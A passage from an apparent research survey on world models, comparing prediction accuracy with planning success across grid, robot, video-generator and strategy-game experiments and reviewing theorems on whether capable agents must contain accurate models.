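As a remedy, they also tried giving prediction errors more weight the closer they were to an expert's path. This helped when there was little training data, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Planners also did worse with models trained only on points very near that path, because real runs stray from it and the models had learned nothing about what happens then.

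### Moving a fixed amount of error

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides a more direct test by holding total accuracy fixed and changing only where the errors fall. An agent in a small grid has 60 moves to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six of them matter: two for the agent's position, two for the key's position, one for whether the agent has the key and one for whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and distracting objects that never affect the reward.

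Wang and colleagues built 48 artificial models that followed the grid's true rules but added random errors to the predictions. They could set the size of the errors separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Then they scored each model in two ways:

Total error = average squared error over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps

Decision-relevant prediction error = the same average over the six relevant numbers, weighted by how much each one affects the value of a situation

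| Where the added errors fall | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers, with larger errors | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

(The total error is never zero because some of the distracting objects move at random.)

The total errors of the second and fourth models differ by only 1%, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The third model has twelve times the total error of the fourth, yet it succeeds as often as a perfect model. Small errors in the relevant numbers also did not reduce success, because the planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest square. Success stayed at 97% until the typical error added at each step exceeded about a tenth of a square, and then fell quickly.

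Wang and colleagues also trained seven neural networks on recorded moves. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model with less error always succeeded more often.

That contrast is partly built into the design. The planner never used the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them could not have changed its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. They also knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, they put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting score predicted success no better than total error did. Among the 48 artificial models, counting one irrelevant number as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98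 to −0.45.

Neither score correctly ranked the seven trained networks by how often they succeeded. Both scores had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so if anything, networks with more error did slightly better, though seven networks are too few to be sure. Wang and colleagues trained one network on only the relevant numbers. It had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulated runs drifted into situations unlike any it had learned from.

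Another network, trained on 12,000 random moves, never reached the goal. An agent moving at random rarely picks up the key, so the network had few examples of pickups. It predicted that the agent would still not have the key after trying to pick it up, so every plan for opening the door appeared to fail. Its average error stayed small because pickups were rare.

Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. A model with errors in that colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but 82% in the new one. Another model had slightly more total error, but in a number that was irrelevant to both tasks, and it stayed at 97%.

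### Errors that change the ranking of actions

Nobody has a list of relevant features for larger models, but *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's error without one. When a planner compares several possible action sequences from the same starting point, some of the error is the same for all of them and the rest differs between sequences.

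Suppose the model represents each scene as a list of numbers. Let p_j be the predicted result of candidate j and z_j the real result, and let p̄ and z̄ be their averages over all the candidates. Then:

Average of |p_j − z_j|² = |p̄ − z̄|² + average of |(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)|²

The first term on the right is the shared error. The second is the relative error, which measures mistakes about how the candidates differ. The two add up exactly because the relative mistakes average to zero.

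For example, suppose a robot arm has to reach position 10. One action would take it to 4 and another to 6, so the second action is better. Here are three models' predictions for the two actions:

| Predictions | Shared error | Relative error | Total error | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Second (right) |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | First (wrong) |
| 10 and 12 | 36 | 0 | 36 | First (wrong) |

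The model in the middle row has the smallest error but puts the actions in the wrong order. The one in the last row has no relative error and still leads to the wrong choice, because it predicts that the second action would overshoot. So shared error isn't always harmless. If the planner ranks candidates by their squared distance from the goal, shared error changes the gap between candidates i and j by

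2 × (p̄ − z̄) · (p_i − p_j)

Because of the dot product, the shared error affects the ranking only through its component along the difference between the candidates. If a model overestimates the arm's final height by the same amount for every action, and the actions differ only in how far they move the arm sideways, the ranking stays the same.

Min and colleagues measured shared and relative error in four types of trained model on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, moving between two rooms, positioning a jointed arm and moving a cube. For each task they used 256 starting points with 300 candidate action sequences each, and ran every candidate in the simulator to find its real result. They then used those results to make two artificial corrections, one removing all the shared error and the other removing all the relative error. They checked how well each corrected model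 ranked the candidates by their real distance from the goal, and how good the 30 candidates it ranked highest were.

Shared error was larger than relative error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, removing the relative error still led to better choices on both measures. Removing the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16, but many of the comparisons were inconclusive.

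In an extreme case from an earlier run with 64 starting points, removing the DINO-WM model's shared error on the arm task cut the total squared error by 92% but barely changed the rank correlation with real distance, which went from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the relative error cut the total by only 8% but raised the correlation to 0.836.

In a separate test with a fifth model, LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues averaged its 30 top-scoring action sequences and ran the average in the simulator. This time, removing the shared error worked better than removing the relative error on the T-shaped block and arm tasks, and neither was clearly better on the other two. The test used a different model, different starting points and a different way of acting. They can't tell which of these changed the result, so there is no general rule about which error to fix first.

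On the cube task, the ranking was no better than chance even when Min and colleagues replaced every prediction with the model's own representation of the real result. Distance between these representations was almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its target, so perfect predictions would not have helped this planner.

### What training for low error does to the differences

Squared error can reward a model for playing down the differences between actions. Let c be how well the predicted differences agree in direction with the real ones, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none, and let g be their predicted size as a fraction of their real size. The relative error, as a fraction of the real differences, is then:

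(1 − c²) + (g − c)²

For any given directional agreement c, the error is lowest when g, the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, equals c. A model with a directional agreement of 0.3 therefore minimizes its error by understating how much the actions differ, predicting differences 30% as large as they really are.

Min and colleagues found this shrinkage when they trained LeWorldModel further on squared error. On the block-pushing task, the predicted differences in long forecasts fell from 71% of their real size to 25%, with no clear change in direction. The agent's success rate fell from 89% to 82%, although the further training may have harmed it in other ways.

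They also report a much more drastic case, in which LeWorldModel was trained without the term that keeps its internal states spread out. The states collapsed together, and prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000 while success fell on every task. This is close to Zhu's imaginary system, which turns every observation into the same constant and so predicts its own states perfectly.

Min and colleagues tried several ways of training models to get the differences right, in 72 training runs that included ordinary training for comparison. Some methods reduced the relative error, but none of those they tested in full control, where the agent repeatedly plans and acts, clearly improved its success rate. On the arm task, one method cut the relative error by 8%, while success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, so an effect of a few points in either direction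 is still possible. The evidence that relative error matters therefore comes mostly from fixed lists of candidates and from corrections that use the true results, which a real agent would not have.

### Video models that guide robots

A video generator can serve as a world model if it shows what a robot's camera would see after each possible action. In *World-In-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested many such generators in simulated buildings and on a simulated robot arm. A controller proposes several plans, the generator produces a video for each, and a language model that can interpret images picks the best plan.

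The videos usually helped. In one task, a robot moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. Its success rate was 50% without a video model and 55% to 65% with one. When the robot had to find where a photograph was taken, the rate rose from 35% to as much as 47%. For handling objects, it rose only from 44.5% to 46.5% at best, although a weaker controller improved from 24% to about 45%.

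Zhang and colleagues found that better-looking videos did not reliably lead to more success. They measured visual quality with programs trained to match human tastes, which did not compare the videos with what really happened. A good-looking video of the wrong room could therefore get a perfect score, so the finding isn't evidence against the value of accuracy.

Success was more closely related to what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, or how reliably the video follows the robot's actions. They measured it by comparing predicted views with real ones. Since this is a measure of accuracy, the study supports judging models by accuracy, as long as the test covers the effects of the agent's actions.

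Training on recorded actions and views also helped. Success in the recognition task was 60.3% with a generator called Wan2.1 trained on 400 examples, and 63.3% when it was trained on 80,000. But the best result, 64.8%, came from Runway's Gen-4, a commercial generator that had no such training and took its instructions as text. Other things therefore matter besides good control over the video.

### Language models as advisers

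*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations trade, build and fight. The models made ordinary forecasts, such as how many cities a civilization would have in 120 turns. They also answered questions about hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival was by nature, and about what would change if someone altered the game, for instance by destroying several cities.

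Four of the models then acted as advisers in 36 saved games. In each game, the same agent wrote a plan, received an adviser's forecasts and advice, and revised the plan. Li and colleagues ran every plan four times for 20 turns and compared the game score with the agent's score after reviewing its own plan. In the table, 0% on a set of questions is a fixed low reference point and 100% is the estimated best possible score.

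| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi made the best ordinary forecasts, but the plans revised with its advice did worst. These differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for each adviser's gain includes zero, and the only clear difference between advisers is the one between Opus and Kimi, at 1.9 points with an interval from 0.6 to 3.5. The gains are in the same order as the scores on hidden facts. With four advisers, that would happen by chance one time in 24, and the chance of matching at least one of the several scores available is higher.

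Two games that Li and colleagues picked out afterwards show that a model's forecasts and its advice can differ in quality. In the first, the agent had given up on two cities because a calculator put their chance of falling at 100%. Opus pointed out that this was their chance of falling if attacked, not the chance of an attack. The agent then moved one defender, bought another and ended with an average of 3.75 cities instead of 1.75. Yet Opus had forecast the original plan's final score badly, giving an 80% range of 132 to 174 when the four runs ended between 83 and 111.

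In the second game, Sol estimated a 7% chance of losing any city, and no city fell in any run. But Sol also recommended higher taxes and more defences. The agent followed the advice, research slowed, and the final score was 8 points lower than under the original plan.

An adviser's value therefore depends on its suggestions as well as its forecasts. To test the forecasts separately, Li and colleagues had each adviser forecast the results of the same six finished plans. Choosing plans by these forecasts gave no clear gain for any of the four advisers. Choosing by trial runs in the game gained 2.4 points over picking a plan at random, so some plans were better than others, but the forecasts were not good enough to identify them.

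### Agents that misuse accurate forecasts

Performance can suffer even when the forecasts are perfect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before taking them. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets.

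Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate with the copy than without it. GPT-4o fell from 40% to 36% and Llama 4 Maverick from 35% to 27%. One model's average did not change, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two percentage points. When the agents had to simulate every action before taking it, the average success rate fell on all four tasks.

This result is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence can't lower an agent's expected utility, because two of the theorem's assumptions fail here. Good assumed that the agent makes the best use of what it learns, but these agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. The evidence also wasn't free, because each simulation in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe uses up one of the agent's limited number of turns. Some of the failures may therefore be due to having fewer turns left to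 act.

The agents that ran the most simulations also failed the most, but this may be because they ran more when a problem was hard. In the study of video models, Zhang and colleagues increased the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 with one generator, and success rose from 53% to 61%. They used a fixed procedure to determine when to simulate and how to use the results, while Qian and colleagues left those decisions to the agents. The models Qian and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the only two that improved were among the newest, so later agents may make better use of the same simulator.

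### Why accuracy sometimes tracks performance closely

Mohammad Babaeizadeh and colleagues at Google found a closer link between accuracy and performance in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), which compared designs for agents that plan from camera images. Designs that predicted future images more accurately tended to perform better, and image accuracy was a better guide to performance than accuracy in predicting rewards.

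One likely reason is the choice of models to compare. Wang and colleagues deliberately included models that were very accurate about irrelevant things and inaccurate about relevant ones, and the reverse. If we take only six of their 48 artificial models, chosen so that both kinds of error grow together, the picture changes:

| Added error, relevant numbers | Added error, irrelevant numbers | Total error | Success rate |
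|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.211 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.588 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.982 | 37% |

With the same grid, planner and scores as before, total error now ranks the models correctly, apart from a tie at the top. So a correlation between accuracy and performance depends partly on which models someone compares. Total accuracy will usually identify a design that predicts everything better than another, but it may favor the worse design when one gains accuracy in one place by losing it in another.

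But ordinary training doesn't always reduce all errors equally. Min and colleagues followed LeWorldModel through ten rounds of training on the block-pushing task. Total error fell by 82%, mostly because the shared error fell by 88%. The relative error fell by only 22%, and the rank correlation between the model's ranking of candidates and their real distance from the goal rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. On the two-room task, total error fell by 68% with no clear improvement in the ranking. Each result comes from a single training run.

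Exploration is also part of the explanation. The agents in the Google study collected their own data as they learned, so a good model could lead an agent to useful experience, which then improved the model further. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained the designs on the same data, some that had done poorly performed as well as the best. In that setting, models that fitted the data better usually performed better, but they were often not the ones that had performed best when the agents had to explore for themselves.

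How closely accuracy tracks performance may also depend on what the images show. In a simulated control task, the robot and the objects it handles often account for most of the movement on the screen, so a model usually has to predict their movement well to predict the images well. A camera in a busy street would also record passing cars, shadows and leaves. Total accuracy should be a worse guide to performance there, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

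### Matching the test to the claim

Yu and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a world model by the use they claim for it. They propose a ladder of evaluations that separates good prediction from usefulness for decisions, so that success on a lower rung doesn't count as evidence for a higher one.

The experiments above show that different claims about a model need different evidence. Ratings of visual quality are enough to show that a generator makes attractive videos. To show that it predicts the results of actions, researchers need to compare its predictions with the real results, including those of actions that are rare in the training data, such as picking up the key. To show that a model helps a planner choose, they need to check how it ranks alternatives from the same starting point. To show that it makes an agent more successful, they need a test in which the agent acts,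 sees what happens and plans again.

The last kind of test comes closest to what a user wants, but its result depends on the whole system, not just the model. In the photograph task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the videos with a simple rule that picks the plan whose predicted view looks most like the photograph. Success rose from 43% to 48% with the same video generator. Comparing two world models by success rate therefore requires keeping the rest of the agent the same, and even then the model with the higher success rate may be the one that better suits that planner.

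## Does an agent with many goals need an accurate model?

As an agent takes on more goals, fewer models are good enough for all of them, just as adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models. If the set of good enough models shrinks far enough, an agent that succeeds at many different goals will need a model close to the truth, and it will matter much less whether we judge models by their predictions or by the actions they lead to. Several theorems are meant to show this, and the strongest do prove a version of it, but there is a difficulty with how they define "many different goals".

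### The good regulator theorem

The best-known version comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as an airport's control tower. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that a successful regulator must model the system it controls. They added that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

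Their proof shows much less than this. Let s be the state of the system, r the regulator's response and z the outcome, which s and r together determine. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z), summed over all outcomes z

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. A heating system might face three equally likely kinds of weather. In two of them it always brings the room to 20°C. In the third it tosses a coin to choose between a setting that gives 20°C and one that gives 25°C. The room is at 20°C five times in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the system always picks the 20°C setting in the third kind of weather, the entropy falls to zero.

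Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a commoner one always lowers the entropy in this way. The best regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator has one fixed response to each state:

r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call this rule, h, a model of the system, but it can be trivial. If one response keeps the outcomes steadiest in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model. A regulator can also meet the theorem's standard by keeping outcomes steadily bad. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which is an excellent regulator by that standard.

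Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that just copied the state would qualify as a model.

Ordinary thermostats raise a separate problem. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway pointed out that a room thermostat senses the outcome, which is the room's temperature, rather than the disturbance, which is the weather. It turns the heating on below one temperature and off above a slightly higher one. It has no information about the weather, the walls or the heater, and it would work just as well if someone doubled the heater's power.

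Conant and Ashby had considered devices like this, and argued that a regulator that acts only after an error can never remove all the variation. It's true that the room has to cool a little before the heating comes on, but few people mind such a small change. Another commenter replied to Kennaway that the feedback loop fits the theorem's setup if it is cut into short time steps, but even then the thermostat's whole rule consists of two temperatures.

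A thermostat can work with little information about the house because it has one goal and can correct its mistakes as they happen. A heating system that had to warm a cold house by 7 a.m. at the lowest cost would need a model of how quickly the house warms up.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarizes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The classical proof covers only linear systems. Ruffini's own theorem covers any regulator and world that can be written as computer programs, but there, having a model means only that the regulator's program shares information with the world's. Neither result requires the agent to have more than one goal.

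### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth's repair does depend on it. In his version, the agent first makes some observations and has to decide what to store. Only later does it learn which task it faces. Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little as it can without ever making a worse choice as a result. Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, what the agent stores must be equivalent to

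P(state of the system | observations)

In other words, it has to store the probability of each state, given everything it has seen.

The proof first considers two sets of observations that lead to the same probabilities. The same response is then best in every task, so storing the difference between the sets would waste space. If the sets lead to different probabilities, at least one possible task has a different best response for each, because that is what "varied enough" means. An agent that treated the two sets as the same would sometimes choose a worse response in that task.

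An agent's observations might imply a 60% chance of rain one morning and an 80% chance another. If its only possible task is an even-money bet on rain, it can store "bet on rain" on both mornings. If the odds could be anything, it has to store the probability itself.

Wentworth's theorem depends on all of its conditions. An agent with unlimited storage could keep a raw recording and analyse it later, and one that knew its task in advance could store only the answer. The agent must also be optimal, and the theorem has no version for agents that are good but not optimal.

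Nayebi (2026) argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that to perform well, an agent must remember differences between histories that change the odds of later events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance after one history and a 30% chance after another, and the agent's memory treats the two histories alike. Whatever it bets, it will win half the time on average across the two, when it could have won 70% of the time. An agent that wins more than half the time on average must be storing something that distinguishes the two histories.

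### Reading a model off an agent's choices

These results concern what an agent remembers about the present state. A planner also has to know what its actions would do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that an agent with a wide enough range of goals needs one.

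The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

Goals combine simple demands, such as being in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n demands that the agent must meet in order. A goal can also let the agent choose between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

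Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n:

Agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance that any policy could achieve

If the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 succeeds at least 40% of the time. This definition doesn't involve beliefs, planning or a model.

To see how the agent's choices reveal P, suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open on at most k of ten pushes, or press the right button and then have it open on more than k of ten. The agent's first button press commits it to one of these options.

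| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent switches buttons at k = 7, so the observer can infer that the probability they wanted is seven out of ten without having to see anyone push the door.

A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.2 it still has to switch at 7, because the wrong button at k = 6 or k = 7 would give it less than 80% of the best chance. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error of the recovered probability:

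Error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, because each push takes two demands (get to the door and push, then see the right result) and the button takes one. For the door, the limits are:

| Pushes | Depth of goal | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

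Cutting the error to a tenth requires goals a hundred times as deep. For deep goals and low failure rates, Richens and colleagues also derive a tighter estimate of the error, with one term that shrinks as 1/n and another as δ/√n, where n is the goal depth and δ is the failure rate.

This test can miss rare events. If the door opened on only one push in 200, it would most likely stay shut for all 100 pushes. Even a perfect agent would therefore press the left-hand button for every k, just as it would if the door never opened.

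Agents with only immediate goals also don't need an accurate model. Suppose an agent just wants a door open at the next step, and it can push, which works 70% of the time, or kick, which works 40% of the time. It would push, but it would also push if the chances were 20% and 10%, so its choice shows which action is better, not how well either works. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals while its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability.

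The method was also tested on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data handled deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's premise. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, which suggests the premise is stricter than it needs to be.

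Richens and colleagues claim only to have proved that the agent's policy contains the information needed to build an accurate model. The agent may not use that information to plan, and the theorem doesn't establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The proof relies mainly on the either-or goals. Each value of k acts like the price of a ticket, so an agent that chooses well at every k is choosing well at every price. An average over all prices is already an accuracy score, so we would expect an agent that passes this test to have an accurate model. It is surprising, though, that the test can consist entirely of goals, with no forecasts.

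### Agents that randomize or can't see everything

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomizing makes the choices less informative. An agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons succeeds half the time at every k. That is at least half the best possible chance, so its failure rate is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes proves that the probability can still be recovered if δ is below 0.5, by finding where the agent starts to favour the other button, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 pushes and δ = 0.4, the error for the door is at most 0.11, compared with at most 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

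Cifuentes shows that the theorem holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals set no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It can even achieve the goal without knowing it. But it still has to press the right button at the start, which requires knowing how often the door opens.

This result depends on goals that refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He also suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Since most real goals have a deadline of some sort, the result may not extend far beyond this setting.

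Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. "Exactly seven openings in ten pushes" covers 120 different sequences, and an agent might struggle with such a goal for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of doors. In his version, the agent only has to choose between two streaks. A good agent would choose two failures in a row (a 9% chance) over ten openings in a row (2.8%), but ten openings over three failures (2.7%). These two choices alone place the door's chance of opening between 69.8% and 75.5%. For agents that don't randomize and have a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

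Nayebi replaces the limit on the worst failure with a limit on the average failure, which is closer to what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment. But the resulting bound on error never falls below the average failure rate, no matter how deep the goals are.

He also shows how much depends on the choice of tests when the agent can't see the full state. Even a perfect record on simple yes-or-no bets doesn't reveal the agent's probabilities, for the same reason that Alice's guesses couldn't distinguish 0.51 from 0.99. Bets at several thresholds do reveal them. With K evenly spaced thresholds and an average failure rate of δ:

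Average squared error ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²)

For a perfect agent, one threshold guarantees a typical error of at most 0.5, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Ten thresholds lower that limit to 0.05, but it rises to 0.32 if the agent has an average failure rate of 5%.

### What the theorems leave open

The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only about n goals of depth n for each transition probability, but those goals have to be about that transition. Their test world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so checking each one at 50 thresholds would take 100,000 goals. If the walls in that world changed colour, some of those goals would amount to "have this wall turn blue more than seven times in ten", and an agent that does well at them must know about the walls. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose many goals all concern food and shelter, so that agent need not know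 about the walls. Nayebi accepts that no theorem can guarantee that an agent tracks a difference its goals never test.

So having many goals doesn't by itself mean that an agent needs a fully accurate model. A delivery robot with a million addresses has a million goals, but it may not need to know the colour of a single front door to achieve them.

An agent can pass every test without having every kind of accuracy. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can have every transition probability right without knowing whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this kind of causal knowledge if its environment may change, for instance if someone cuts the wire between the two, but not if only its goals change.

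In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent meets the premise. They prove that an imperfect agent of a standard type (one that chooses actions based only on the current state and never randomizes) can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get deeper. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete some step is about 63% less likely to complete it 100 times in a row. After 230 repetitions, it exceeds even a limit of δ = 0.9. The small errors in the bottom row of the earlier table may therefore not apply to any real agent.

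Lu and colleagues argue that competent agents know only parts of the world. Completing a purchase on a website may depend on logging in and picking the right version of a product, and an agent can be completely wrong about the rest of the site without failing. They therefore test one transition at a time, by having the agent choose between exactly r openings and exactly r + 1. If a good agent with ten pushes prefers seven openings to both six and eight, the probability of an opening is between 7/11 and 8/11. The error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of pushes, except for a part due to the agent's failure rate, which more pushes don't remove. But their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows a fact that the tester already knows.

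The theorems also don't show that a more accurate model makes an agent more competent, only that broad competence requires an accurate model. And they don't help an agent that lacks the capacity to model everything, because it still has to leave something out.

### Does evolution favour accurate senses?

An animal's senses have limited capacity, and natural selection favors them for helping the animal survive and reproduce, not for being accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution therefore produces senses that hide the truth, much as desktop icons hide a computer's circuits.

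His argument is strongest when an intermediate amount of something gives the highest payoff. For example, suppose an animal fishes in pools with depths from 1 to 6, all equally common. Shallow pools hold few fish, and fish in deep pools are hard to catch, so the payoffs from shallowest to deepest are 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0. The animal has to choose between two pools, and its eyes can produce only two signals.

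One kind of eye separates depths 1 to 3 from depths 4 to 6. No other pair of signals gives a better estimate of depth, but this pair is useless for fishing because both groups have an average payoff of 4.67. Another kind of eye separates depths 3 and 4 from the rest. An animal with this eye finds at least one middling pool five times in nine, and its average payoff is 6.44. Yet its signals don't improve its estimate of depth, because the average depth is 3.5 whichever signal it gets.

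Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) give a general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two strategies for using a signal. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world given the signal, and goes by the payoff in that state. The "fitness-only" strategy goes by the average payoff given the signal. If payoffs and starting probabilities are random, the chance that fitness-only does strictly better is at least

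(N − 3) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible signals. That is 78% for ten signals and 98% for 100.

The truth strategy considers only the most probable state, however, and an accurate agent need not do that. Suppose signal A means a 60% chance of a payoff of 5 and a 40% chance of nothing, while signal B means a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 9. The truth strategy compares 5 with 4 and chooses A, although A is worth 3 on average and B is worth 6. An agent that kept the full probabilities and weighted the payoffs by them would choose B. It would do exactly as well as the fitness-only strategy and could also answer questions about the world. The theorem therefore shows that discarding probabilities lowers an agent's average payoff, which a defender of accuracy would readily accept.

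The fishing example doesn't have this flaw, because the animal can't perceive everything, but the animal has only one goal. Berke and colleagues (2022) make this their main objection in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. A person may see a stick as firewood one minute and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same both times. If perception can't adjust to the current goal, it has to serve all of the person's goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between payoff-based and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

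The pools show how this can happen. Suppose the animal also needs deep water to escape from predators, with payoffs of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as depth increases, and shallow water to cross, with the same payoffs in reverse. All three needs are equally common. The table gives the animal's average payoff with each of three kinds of eye, and the average squared error of its best estimate of depth.

| Depths the eye separates | Squared error | Fishing | Escaping | Crossing | Average payoff |
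|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 from the rest | 2.92 | 6.44 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.48 |
| 1–3 from 4–6 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 5.89 |
| 1–2 from 3–6 | 0.92 | 5.56 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.07 |

With three goals, the accurate eye does better than the one built for fishing, but the best is the third or its mirror image, which separates depths 5 and 6 from the rest. Like the accurate eye, it sorts pools by depth, but it divides them at a slightly less accurate point because that helps with fishing. Adding goals has made the best eye much more like the most accurate one, though the two still differ.

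The mix of goals matters as well as their number. If the animal fished half the time and divided the rest equally between escaping and crossing, the fishing eye would average 5.72 and the accurate eye 5.58. An animal whose eyes could change with its needs would average 6.48, more than any of the three in the table, and would have less use for a single accurate picture. Berke and colleagues' argument therefore depends on perception being as inflexible as they assume.

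It also applies only to features that bear on some goal. Bees navigate by the polarization of light from the sky, a pattern that people can barely see. People have far more goals than bees, but until recently almost none of them depended on that pattern.

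## When other agents react to what an agent believes

The pools in the fishing example stay the same whatever the animal believes about them. But a competitor or a negotiating partner may behave differently because of what an agent believes. The agent can then earn more with a false model than with the exactly true one.

### Two firms in one market

He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, show this with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and more output from either lowers the price for both. In the simplest case there are no costs, and apart from random noise:

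Price = 1 − q₁ − q₂

A firm earns the price times its own output. If its rival produces q₂, the firm's best output is (1 − q₂)/2. Two firms that know the demand curve therefore each produce 1/3, sell at a price of 1/3 and earn 1/9, or about 0.111.

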